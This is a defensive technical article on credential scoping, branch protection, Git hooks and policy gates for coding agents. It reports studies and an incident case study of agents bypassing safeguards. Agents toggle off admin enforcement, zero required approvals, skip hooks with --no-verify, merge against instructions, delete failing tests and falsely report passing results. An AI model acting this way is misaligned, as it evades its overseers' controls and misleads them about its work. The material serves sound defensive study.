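# Scoping version-control and CI credentials so that coding agents cannot bypass quality gates

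## What quality gates check and how credentials can switch them off

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for editing files, running commands and using services such as GitHub, where many software teams keep and review their code. Teams give these agents whole tasks, from the first edit to the finished change. A change must pass a series of checks and approvals, called quality gates, before it reaches customers. Some gates are automatic, such as a test suite, while others need a person's approval.

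An agent needs credentials to reach the team's services. An account identifies the agent, or the person whose account it borrows. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a server in place of a password. Each token has token permissions, which are the kinds of action it allows, such as writing code or administering a repository. Some permissions let the holder change the settings of quality gates, so an agent with such a token could turn off even carefully built gates.

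### From working copy to deployment

Suppose a team asks an agent to fix how an online shop rounds sales tax. The agent starts in a working copy, a set of the project's files on the machine where the agent runs, often a developer's laptop. Git, the version-control program most teams use, records the project's history in a repository. The agent edits the tax function and may also edit its tests, which are short pieces of code that call the function with a known input and fail if the result differs from the expected one. A tool-call hook can already act as a gate at this stage. It is a script that the agent's software runs before or after one of the agent's actions, and it can refuse an action such as an edit to the test folder.

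The agent then saves its edits as a commit, a recorded step in the history. Git can run a script at this point, called a Git hook, which might check formatting or run a few fast tests. Client-side hooks run on the machine where the commit is made, and whoever makes the commit can skip these checks with the `--no-verify` flag.

A push sends commits to the server's copy of the repository. The agent normally pushes to its own branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. The main branch, from which the team builds its product, should be protected, so that the server refuses changes that break set rules. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new rule blocks both deletion of the branch and force pushes, which replace a branch's existing history instead of adding to it. The team has to turn on required reviews and required tests itself. Teams can also use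 rulesets, GitHub's newer form of branch protection, which can be layered and applied to a whole organisation. Either form can have a bypass list of accounts, teams or apps that are exempt from a rule.

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into the main one (GitLab calls it a merge request). This usually triggers continuous integration (CI), which runs builds and tests automatically on a server. CI should test the head commit, the latest commit in the pull request, and report the result to GitHub. If the team has made that result a required check, GitHub blocks the merge until the result is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". The branch rule can also require approving reviews, including one from a code owner, a person or team listed in a repository file as the required reviewer for certain paths. For the tax change, the code owner might be whoever looks after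 billing.

The merge may go through a merge queue, which tests each change together with those ahead of it. Deployment then puts the merged code into service, often first on a staging system, which is a private copy of the product. GitHub can require a successful staging deployment before the merge.

| Point in the path | Gate | Where it runs | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tool-call hook | The agent's machine | Anyone who can write to the agent's settings files, which may include the agent |
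| Commit | Client-side Git hook | The agent's machine | Anyone who can write to the working copy |
| Push | Branch rule against direct pushes and force pushes | GitHub's server | Repository administrators, and custom roles with permission to edit rules |
| CI run | Builds and tests | CI server | Anyone who can change the tests or the CI configuration on the branch |
| Required check | Rule that looks for a passing result | GitHub's server | Administrators change the rule; any account with write permission can set a result, unless the rule names one app as the source |
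| Review | Required approvals, code owners | GitHub's server | Administrators change the rule; accounts with write permission supply the approvals |
| Merge | Merge queue | GitHub's server | Administrators |
| Deployment | Staging run or release approval | Deployment service | Whoever can edit the deployment settings |

Any program that can write files on the agent's machine can alter the gates there. Gates on the server are harder to bypass, but only as long as the agent's credential does not let it change their settings.

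### Reward hacking

Developers train coding agents largely by running the agents' work against tests and rewarding a pass. Reward hacking occurs when an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the work. *Coding or Cheating?*, a 2026 paper on such training, attributes this to the reward capturing only part of the objective, and therefore expects training to reinforce a trick that earns the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution. Known tricks include deleting tests and writing code that recognises the inputs a test will use. The agent need not intend to deceive. In everyday work, a passing CI result takes the place of the training reward, and a habit rewarded in training can carry over.

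*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case from a real session. A user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together, after a feature was removed. The agent converted 16 tests in one file. When another test kept failing, the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, it noted the deletion and judged that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then told the user, with a tick, that the integration tests had been converted.

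That change compiled and passed linting, an automatic search for common errors and bad style. A CI run would have found no failure, because a deleted test cannot fail. That leaves review, where a person reading the changed lines could notice the missing test. A code-owner rule on the test files would require the right person to look. With an administrator's credential, the agent could have merged the change before anyone looked.

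### How often to expect it

Zhang and the team at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, searched 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work. They found severe cases of misreported success and of evading oversight, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents merged pull requests into the main branch without authorisation, and others falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent. At that rate, a team running 200 sessions a week would see about four severe cases of each kind, though its rate may well differ because it will have a different mix of models and tasks.

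Test environments have produced much higher counts. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard agent software and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. METR counts as cheating any gain that a model gets by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids.

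The time horizon then depended on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, its normal practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval so wide (13 to 11,400 hours) that the estimate is of little use. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement and says that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how much a model cheats. For a software team, the spread matters more than any single figure. A manager who treats every green check as finished work is using the third method, which counts cheating as success.

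OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related failure by an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model was attempting a public benchmark for training small language models, and OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results as a GitHub pull request. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past restrictions meant to block outside access, and opened a public pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. After this and other incidents, the company paused access to the model. It later restored limited access with monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions.

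The model followed one of its conflicting sets of instructions, which is hardly sabotage. The technical barrier that should have settled the conflict had a gap.

Newer models differ so much in how often they reward hack that no single rate is worth planning around. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that tests by the security company Gray Swan found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheat probability of 11%, which was the best result of any model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The rate therefore varies with the test, but much more with the model. Teams change models often, sometimes with one line of configuration, so the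 gates have to work for whichever model comes next.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), however, found that pull requests written with agents' help added more tests, and changed or deleted fewer existing ones, than pull requests written by people alone. A missing test therefore doesn't show that an agent was involved, and people often delete tests for good reasons. Planning for bypasses is still justified by the small fraction of severe sessions and the damage that one of them can do.

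### Two powers in one credential

A developer who maintains a repository often uses one login to push branches, open pull requests, approve colleagues' work and edit the protection rules on the main branch. An agent that runs under this login can do all of this too, and the server cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

The login lets its holder both propose work and change the rules on that work, and a team should keep these two powers separate. Proposing work means reading the code, pushing to a working branch, opening a pull request and responding to comments. Changing the rules means, for example, removing a required check, adding an account to a bypass list or editing the deployment settings. Everything that follows aims to let the agent propose work without ever being able to change the rules.

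On GitHub, an administrator may be able to bypass a branch protection rule without editing it. According to GitHub's documentation, these rules do not by default apply to people with administrator permission or to custom roles with permission to bypass branch protections. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" extends the rules to them. This helps prevent accidents, but an agent with an administrator's credential can still switch the setting off.

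Removing an agent's administrator rights prevents most bypasses, but write permission still allows some. An agent needs write permission to push a branch to the team's repository, and on GitHub that permission also lets it set the state of any status check. The account proposing a change could therefore also report that the change had passed. To prevent this, the team can name a particular GitHub App (an integration with its own identity) as the expected source of each required check. GitHub then refuses the merge if the result came from anywhere else. An agent that uses a person's account can also approve changes as that person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes this at a fintech startup, where an agent session had submitted the only valid approval behind 71 merges.

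A team should tell the agent to leave the gates alone, but instructions work unevenly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. On simple programming tasks, every version of the prompt compared told the models not to modify the tests. Stricter wording around that sentence cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks. On one set of larger, more realistic projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time despite strict wording. These rates are for 2025 models and are now out of date, but the comparison with a permission is still useful. Making the test files read-only stopped models from passing by editing them, although other shortcuts remained open.

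Locking the tests may also remove much of the payoff from tampering. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed training runs of one of its own models in an environment it had already hardened. The model tampered with the tests' expected answers in 3.69% of runs and with the surrounding test machinery in 8.25%. Those runs passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% overall. The lower pass rates are consistent with the locks working, but the model may have tampered mostly on tasks it was going to fail anyway.

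Tests sometimes contain mistakes, so an agent that cannot change the rules will sometimes be stuck for a legitimate reason and need a way to hand the problem to a person. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on one of the harder task sets fell from 54% to 9%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. In a normal repository, the agent can open a pull request that proposes and explains a correction to the test, and someone who is allowed to change the rules decides whether to accept it.

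### Faults that no gate tests for

Perfectly scoped credentials ensure that the checks a team chose are the checks that ran, but they don't extend what those checks examine. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much checks can miss. Agents were given 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that tried each feature separately and hidden tests that used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. The written specification already required everything in the hidden tests.

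All the leading agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, and all did worse on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two scores (the 90th percentile) widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, since honest programmers also write features that work separately but fail together. The distinction hardly matters to someone relying on the gate, because the visible tests pass either way.

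The Qwen Team calls tests and other automatic checks "proxies for intent, never the intent itself". If the online shop has no test for an invoice with a refund, and no reviewer thinks of refunds, a change that handles them incorrectly can pass every gate in the table without anyone bypassing one.

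## Twelve weeks at a company whose agents used an administrator's account

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software reads a borrower's financial documents, extracts the figures and drafts a memo for the analyst who makes the credit decision. Between July and October 2026, coding agents contributed to most changes to its code. Many of the agents used the GitHub account of the technical lead, Adam Manji, which had permission to change the branch rules. Manji later compared GitHub's records with the agents' saved transcripts and published the results in an October preprint, *Who Approved This?*. The 71 merges mentioned earlier come from this study.

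### One login for the lead and the agents

The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers, who reviewed pull requests and wrote code with agents. Every agent session (one run of an agent, from its instructions to its final report) used Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Manji ran many sessions in parallel and gave them different jobs. An orchestrator session tracked the work, wrote instructions for other sessions and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Each of the other sessions handled one feature or data task, and a session could start a worker for a single step.

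None of these agents had a GitHub account of their own. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' accounts, and Manji's sessions used Manji's account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and administer branch protection.

Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's controls over the data it handles, because prospective clients wanted to know how it would protect their confidential documents. SOC 2 expects a company to authorise, test and approve changes. Bashi chose to offer review by a second person as evidence that it did so, although SOC 2 does not require such a review.

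The company's rule covered two branches, main and production. Every change to main and every release to production had to go through a pull request. Someone other than the author had to approve the pull request, and it had to pass a required check named `test`. A push to production deployed the code automatically. The rule deliberately did not cover merges between working branches.

### Matching GitHub's records to the transcripts

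The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July, when it created the repository, and 16 October. Of these, 657 (84%) showed signs of agent work. An explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, appeared on 229. Manji inferred that agents had also opened the other 428, which had no marker but came from the lead's account. Transcripts were available for 342 of those 428 and largely support the inference, since they contained the command that opened the pull request in 330 cases.

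Manji excluded 63 pull requests from a dependency bot, a program that proposes updates to the outside libraries a project uses. For each of the remaining 723 merges, a script searched GitHub's records for an approval from an account other than the author's and a successful run of the required check. Both had to come before the merge and refer to the head commit. GitHub enforces these conditions itself on a branch with the right settings, so the script was mainly meant to find merges where GitHub had not enforced them.

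These records show which account acted, but not who was using it. Manji therefore searched about 2,240 session files for commands that approved or merged pull requests, and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed. The event had to follow within ten minutes for a direct command, or within four hours for a script that waited for tests. A hand check of a random sample confirmed all 15 approvals and 14 of 15 merges. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so this evidence starts on 14 September and misses nearly eight weeks of the study.

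### Results by period

Bashi tightened its approval rule in steps. Until 27 September, administrators could merge without an approval, and mostly did. From 28 September to 2 October, the team worked under the rule, but agents using the lead's administrator login suspended it for individual merges, most of them during urgent security work. From 3 October, the rule stayed in force.

| Period | Merges | Valid approval | Passing check | Both |
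|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, merges into main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

Merges lacked approval far more often than they lacked passing tests. In the setup period, 264 merges had no prior approval from anyone but the author, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier revision. All six failures after 3 October were on working branches, where the rule did not apply.

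GitHub's enforcement should produce the perfect score seen on main. A rule that binds administrators can evidently hold while agents use an administrator's login, as long as nobody switches it off. From 28 September, GitHub also dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because a later commit had changed the head. All but one of those pull requests received a fresh approval before merging. The exception was a production release during the security work, which an approver signed off five hours late.

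The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour in the setup period to 21.7 hours afterwards, and merges per week rose from 45 to 129. In the same weeks, the team changed its test jobs and merging routine and worked through a backlog, so Manji attributes neither increase to the rule.

### The 71 approvals

Of the 263 merges into main after 3 October, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The other 71 pull requests were opened from engineers' accounts and approved only from the lead's account. For these, the project-management session had a model review the change, confirmed that the checks on the head commit had passed, and submitted an approval through the lead's account, which GitHub recorded as the technical lead's. In 57 of the 71, the change itself carried agent markers, so one agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval,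 although GitHub's record showed two people.

Agent sessions also submitted all 86 approvals that the lead's account gave to colleagues' pull requests in that period and the transition before it, not counting approvals of the dependency bot's pull requests. Sessions and their scripts made 310 of the account's 317 merges.

None of this broke the rule, which required only approval from a different account, and Manji meant the process to work this way. Manji had made the decision behind some approvals and left others to a session instructed to look for faults, but kept no record of which were which. The 71 merges therefore can't all be counted as changes that no person looked at. Nobody can now establish who decided on each one, and 43 had reached production by the end of the study.

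The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts are probably better evidence of human review, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and could only ask the engineers what they did. One said that review agents read the changed lines, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided. This engineer gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and the other gave it 4.

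On 16 October, the first engineer approved two pull requests on condition that a particular fix would follow. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both pull requests without the fix.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully may still approve the agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 65 of the other 97 developers (67%). The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

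Studies of public repositories could easily miss a case like Bashi's. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, examined 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents, mostly from mid-2025. They found that automated accounts had carried out only 54 of the merges (0.24%), and that a person had completed a review first in 33 of those. But they identified automated accounts by GitHub's account type and by words such as "bot" or "claude" in the login name. An agent working through a person's login would normally count as that person, so their figure does not measure how common Bashi's arrangement is.

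### The incidents, from August to October

The first incident in the study happened on 19 August, before any company rule on approvals was in force. A session started a worker to do research and explicitly told it to report back and take no action, but the worker merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the worker's report. The later approval rule would only partly prevent a repeat. GitHub now refuses an unapproved merge into main, but any session with the lead's login can still merge an approved pull request, even if its instructions forbid it.

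On 25 September a session turned on the setting that applies branch protection to administrators. About an hour later another session turned it off. That session and its workers then merged nine pull requests as an administrator, none of them approved, and turned the setting back on about two hours after it was turned off. Manji doesn't count these merges as violations because the team only began working under the rule the following Monday, 28 September.

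Two days after that start, the team recorded an emergency change to cover its security work. One bypass came before that record, on 29 September, when a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. The exception was deliberate, but it broke the company's rule, and no emergency had been recorded to cover it. Anyone who checked the settings before or after those ten seconds would have found nothing wrong.

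Under the emergency change, scripts removed administrator enforcement before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards, on main and once on production. Sixteen merges went through this way without prior approval. Manji counts these as violations too, bringing the total to 17 with the one on 29 September. Thirteen of the 17 received approval afterwards and four never did. Manji expects SOC 2's provisions for emergency changes to distinguish late approval under a recorded procedure from no approval at all, so an auditor might judge the two groups differently.

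While enforcement was off, only the merge script still checked test results. On 1 October, after a failed job was re-run, the script read a combined pull request status instead of the result of the required check, wrongly treated the tests as passed, and merged four pull requests. Three had a completed, failed run of `test`, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The company's change log listed all four as green.

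The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the four changes may not have caused the failure. The log entries were still false, and the emergency change doesn't excuse them, although it does explain the missing enforcement.

The study does not identify which combined status the script used. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commit statuses* describes one that covers only simple results that outside services attach to a commit. GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, produces records called checks instead, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. That combined status can therefore show success when a GitHub Actions test job has failed. Bashi has since changed its script to read the required check on the head commit.

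The last incident involved a stack, a chain of pull requests each built on the branch of the one below. Only the bottom pull request targets main. Agents had redesigned the product's screens in a stack of eight, and one engineer had approved all eight within ten minutes, each with a written review. On 14 October the orchestrator session merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, from the top down.

Each of those merges added a commit to the pull request below, giving it a new head. By the time the session reached that pull request, its approval was for an old revision and its tests had not run on the new one. Six of the seven merges lacked valid evidence for this reason. On a protected branch, Bashi's settings would have dismissed the old approvals and required a new test run, but protection covered only main and production. The tests on the six new revisions started 8 to 11 minutes after the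 merges, and all passed.

These merges broke no company rule. Bashi intended to combine stacks on working branches and check the combined result before merging it into main, where the gate worked. GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval of the bottom pull request, the engineer approved the new revision, and the required check passed before the merge. That final approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. GitHub's record does not show whether the engineer examined the combined change as closely as the separate parts, and it attributes all seven quick merges to the technical lead.

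GitHub had already introduced a type of stack without this gap, announced on 30 July in *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026). According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, every pull request in such a stack must meet the rules of the branch the whole stack will merge into. GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* adds that the stack must be merged from the bottom up. Bashi's top-down merges suggest that its agents had built an ordinary chain of branches instead, though the study does not mention the feature.

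### Corrections that were only text

When an agent did something it should not have, the team often wrote a standing correction into a memory file for later sessions to read. It wrote 45 of these between 21 September and 8 October. Mechanisms fully enforced only 3 of them and partly enforced 7, and the other 35 were just text. Those 35 could affect a later session only if someone gave it the file, and even then the agent might not comply, since the research worker had already ignored a direct instruction.

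Manji does not report how often later sessions broke these corrections. The count therefore describes how Bashi tried to control its agents but can't establish how well the written corrections worked. A language model helped classify the corrections, and no second person classified them independently.

Manji argues that agents created no new type of control failure. People shared logins, and scripts misread test results, long before coding agents existed. Agents triggered those weaknesses more often, because their sessions approved and merged work many times a day. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, although changes made through GitHub's website would not appear there. The transcripts also don't establish whether a person had decided on each change.

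### How much weight the study can bear

The evidence comes from one repository at one company with three engineers, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. That is enough to show that these failures happen in real work, but not to estimate how often they happen on other teams, especially those that give agents separate accounts or deny them administrator rights.

Manji was also the person under study, the lead who directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. Claude helped analyse the data and draft the paper, though Manji reports checking every figure. The code and transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the work on the original data. Manji plans to release the analysis scripts and summary tables, and suggests that the check would be a stronger test if one of the engineers re-ran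 it.

The results by period are the most reliable because they come from GitHub's own records of approvals, checks and merges. The evidence for the incidents is weaker. Bashi's GitHub plan did not include API access to the organisation's audit log, so the history of rule changes comes from transcripts and from a change log that agents helped to write, the same log that listed the four merges of 1 October as green. Any incident that left no trace in either source would be missing from the study, so the true number could be higher.

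More data would not show who decided, because nobody recorded the decisions at the time. Manji proposes separate accounts for agents and a rule that counts only people's approvals, but Bashi had tried neither. Three days after the study period ended, Bashi's agents were still using the lead's account and its stack branches were still unprotected.

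## Local Git hooks and the --no-verify flag

Three kinds of client-side Git hook can stop a change before GitHub receives it, and one flag, `--no-verify`, skips all three.

A pre-commit hook runs at the start of `git commit`, before Git has the commit message, according to Git's manual. If the script exits with a non-zero status, which signals failure, Git abandons the commit. Teams use this hook for quick checks such as formatting, linting and type checking. A commit-msg hook runs once the message exists and can reject one that lacks a ticket number, for example. A pre-push hook runs before Git sends commits to the server, so it runs less often and can take longer. Collabora, whose engineer contributed Git's newest hook features, gives an example of a pre-push hook that runs a linter and a leak detector.

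The `--no-verify` flag skips the pre-commit and commit-msg hooks on `git commit` and the pre-push hook on `git push`. Git doesn't record the flag's use in the commit, so a reviewer can't tell from the pull request whether the hooks ran.

Git offers the `--no-verify` flag because hooks sometimes get in the way of sensible work. *Git: How to skip hooks* (2023) gives the examples of saving unfinished work, trying an experiment and testing the hooks themselves. Without the flag, one broken hook could also stop everybody from committing. GitHub Desktop, a graphical program for Git, has a "Commit anyway" button for when a hook fails. GitHub's documentation warns that this overrides checks the team may rely on.

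These uses depend on a person who understands the failure, decides to skip the check and comes back to it later, but an agent's session may end after the commit. The developer tupe12334 reports in *How I Stopped My AI Coding Assistant from Cheating on Git Hooks* that Claude Code was adding the flag to almost every commit in a project whose hooks ran a linter, a formatter and type checks.

### Why a client-side hook cannot be a boundary

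A coding agent that makes commits can usually change both the client-side hook files and the machine they run on. The server receives only the finished commits, so it cannot determine whether a hook passed, failed or never existed.

Hooks can also be missing by accident. Git traditionally keeps them in `.git/hooks`, a folder that `git clone` does not copy. A fresh clone, including one that a cloud agent makes for a single task, has no project hooks until someone installs them.

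Since Git 2.54, a team can define a hook in a configuration file instead of copying a script into every repository, according to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026). The file can apply to one repository, one user or the whole machine. According to Git's release notes, several commands can also run for the same event. An administrator could cover every repository on a machine by adding a linter to the machine-wide file, which ordinary accounts usually can't edit. However, `--no-verify` still skips the hook, wherever it is defined.

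### Five ways to stop an agent using the flag

| Control | What it covers | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Any agent that reads the file | Sessions that don't follow it | A few minutes, and some space in every session's instructions |
| Deny rule in the agent's permissions | Commands that match a pattern, in one agent product | The same request in a different form | A few lines for each product |
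| Tool-call hook | The flag anywhere in a command the agent issues | Git commands inside programs that the command starts | A package to install and maintain |
| Wrapper around `git` | Every program that finds Git in the usual way | Programs that reach Git by another route | Restricts people as well as agents |
| Read-only Git configuration | Changes to which hooks run | The flag itself | Some ordinary Git commands can't save their settings |

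The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to stop AI agents from bypassing pre-commit hooks* recommends giving the agent written instructions, even though they enforce nothing. Its sample text tells the agent to fix the problem the hook found or, if the hook is broken, to repair it in a separate commit. The guide also cites a user's report that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got past both an instruction and deny rules in six consecutive commits. Anthropic closed the report as "not planned". This is one user's account of a model that Anthropic has since replaced, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

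A deny rule makes the agent's software refuse commands that match a pattern. The guide's rules for Claude Code catch `--no-verify` only when it comes directly after `git commit` or `git push`. Pattern syntax differs between products and versions, so a team should check its agent's current documentation and then test the rule.

A tool-call hook can read the whole command. The package block-no-verify, which tupe12334 wrote, does this for Claude Code. The settings go in `.claude/settings.json`:

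```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Bash",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "pnpm exec block-no-verify" }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Before Claude Code runs a command with its Bash tool, it passes the command to the block-no-verify package. If the package finds the `--no-verify` flag, it blocks the command, and the agent receives an explanation instead of the command's result. The package has to distinguish between Git subcommands, because `-n` means `--no-verify` on `git commit` but a dry run on `git push`. It also has to ignore commit messages that only mention the flag.

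Claude Code blocks the command only if the hook exits with status 2. Most other errors let the command through, so a missing package turns the control off without stopping any work. The settings file is also in the working copy, where the agent may be able to edit it. A team can prevent this by putting the hook in centrally managed settings. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) lists managed permissions among Claude Code's controls. Koch's review of vendor documentation, which closed in September 2026, also found hooks in Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf and OpenHands.

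According to tupe12334, Claude Code now fixes lint errors instead of skipping the check, though the post gives no counts. The package deliberately does not apply in a developer's own terminal, because a developer can judge whether a lint error is a false positive.

The tool-call hook reads only the command that the agent issues, not the programs that the command starts, so the guide overstates its case in calling the hook the only layer that reliably enforces the rule. The guide adds a second entry for GitHub tools that the agent reaches through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. But when such a tool creates a commit through GitHub's API, no client-side hooks run and there is no `--no-verify` flag to detect, so only a server-side check covers the commit.

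A wrapper is a small script, also named `git`, that the machine finds before the real program. It blocks commands that use `--no-verify` and passes the rest on. One wrapper can cover several agents and the scripts they run, but a developer with a good reason to use the flag has to disable the wrapper first. The guide puts the wrapper in the user's own `bin` folder, where an agent running as that user could change it. Putting it in a folder that only the machine's administrator can write to prevents this.

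A sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, can make Git's configuration and hooks folder read-only. The agent then can't delete a hook or edit the configuration to point Git at different hooks. It can still use `--no-verify`, because that option is set on a single command rather than stored. A read-only configuration therefore works best alongside a tool-call hook. The main inconvenience is that Git also saves ordinary settings in its configuration, such as the link between a new local branch and its counterpart on the server.

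Teams that need more control can deny the agent `git commit` and give it a separate tool for making commits. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook credits this design to Chris Richardson. The team then decides what runs before each commit, but must build and maintain the tool.

### A commit that needed the flag

A blanket ban on `--no-verify` would also block legitimate uses. Zeyliger's *test: use --no-verify in git commit tests to skip hooks* repaired a test in Shelley, a coding agent. The test makes commits in its own working folder to check whether Shelley reports the change in the repository's state. It was failing because the machine's commit-msg hook for all repositories required every agent-made commit to include a "Prompt:" section, and the test's commits had none.

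The fix added `--no-verify` to the helper function that makes the setup commits and to the scripted message that causes Shelley to commit. None of these commits would become part of the product. The commit with the fix had a "Prompt:" section, so it followed the rule the test was bypassing.

The effect of banning `--no-verify` depends on where the ban applies. A wrapper around `git` would block the test's commits, and removing the flag would bring back the original failure, so the test could not pass on that machine without some other change. A tool-call hook that checks only shell commands would let the agent run the test, because the flag is inside the test's code. A crude text search would have blocked the fix itself, because the fix's title contains the flag.

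Keeping personal Git settings out of the test would be cleaner, because the result wouldn't depend on whose machine runs it. An agent banned from using `--no-verify` could propose that change or ask a person to approve an exception. The ban should cover commits to the team's repository, but not commits that a test makes and throws away.

### An experiment with a written rules file

Many teams rely on written instructions for more than hooks, as Bashi did with most of its 45 corrections. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a preprint from November, Dhuri (2026) tested what an instruction file does when an agent reaches a boundary. The 278-word file covered topics such as handling money, passwords and retried requests. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on small repositories with this file, with a neutral file of about the same length, and with no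 file. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

Three of the agents also faced four temptations that Dhuri had built:

- an endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests) that refused the agent, next to an old route marked "do not use";
- a destructive administrator's route, with a powerful access token lying in a file;
- a planted instruction to send a token to another endpoint;
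- a planted recommendation to install an invented package.

For each temptation, the version of the rules file in use had one extra rule against it. The first three temptations involved requests to a mock service, and a gate could be placed in front of it. The gate was a filter that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no language model.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without the file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests involved. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused them in 3 of those 7.

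These figures can't show whether the rules file prevents crossings. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the file, both behind the gate and in the open. Because of an error in the run script, only neutral-file runs took place in the open, so it is unknown how many forbidden requests would have got through with the rules file alone. Comparing 5 in 90 with 7 in 45 doesn't isolate the file's effect, because the file and the gate both differ between the two groups. The difference between 3 attempts and 2 is also far too small to support a conclusion.

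The file may have made OpenCode less likely to use a token it had found, but five runs in each condition are too few to be sure. Without the file, OpenCode sent the token to the service in all five runs on that temptation. With a rule against using credentials that the task had not supplied, the token reached the service in none of the five runs, though the gate had to block one attempt.

The file also caused failures on ordinary tasks. One rule required a special key on any request that a caller might retry, so that the program would not make the same payment twice. Codex CLI required the key even when the task had not asked for one. Dhuri's hidden tests, written from the task descriptions, sent no key and failed. Codex CLI's average score on them fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

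In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The agent's own tests did pass, so it wasn't simply lying about the results. The 11 steps came from only four repositories, where an early mistake carried over into later steps. Even so, a team that read only the agent's report would have accepted broken work.

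None of Dhuri's boundaries involved `--no-verify`, and each combination of agent, repository and file normally ran only once. Four agents read the same sentence in two different ways, which is the more useful result for a team choosing between an instruction and an enforced rule. A filter with a fixed list applies the same rule to every agent, but only for requests that someone has put on the list.

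### Policy checks on the agent's actions

Some newer systems decide whether to allow an action based on what the agent did earlier in the session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents one called FORGE, which runs outside the language model. It records the agent's edits, commands and results, and which of them could have influenced which. Before allowing an action, FORGE checks this record against the team's written policy.

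FORGE's example for GitHub's Copilot Chat puts a gate in front of `git push`. Every edit must be followed by a passing scan for common security faults and another for leaked secrets. Edits to the list of outside packages must also be followed by a passing scan for known vulnerabilities. FORGE determines whether a scan passed from the scanner's output and ignores the agent's account of it. The gate sits outside Git, so adding `--no-verify` to the push does not skip it.

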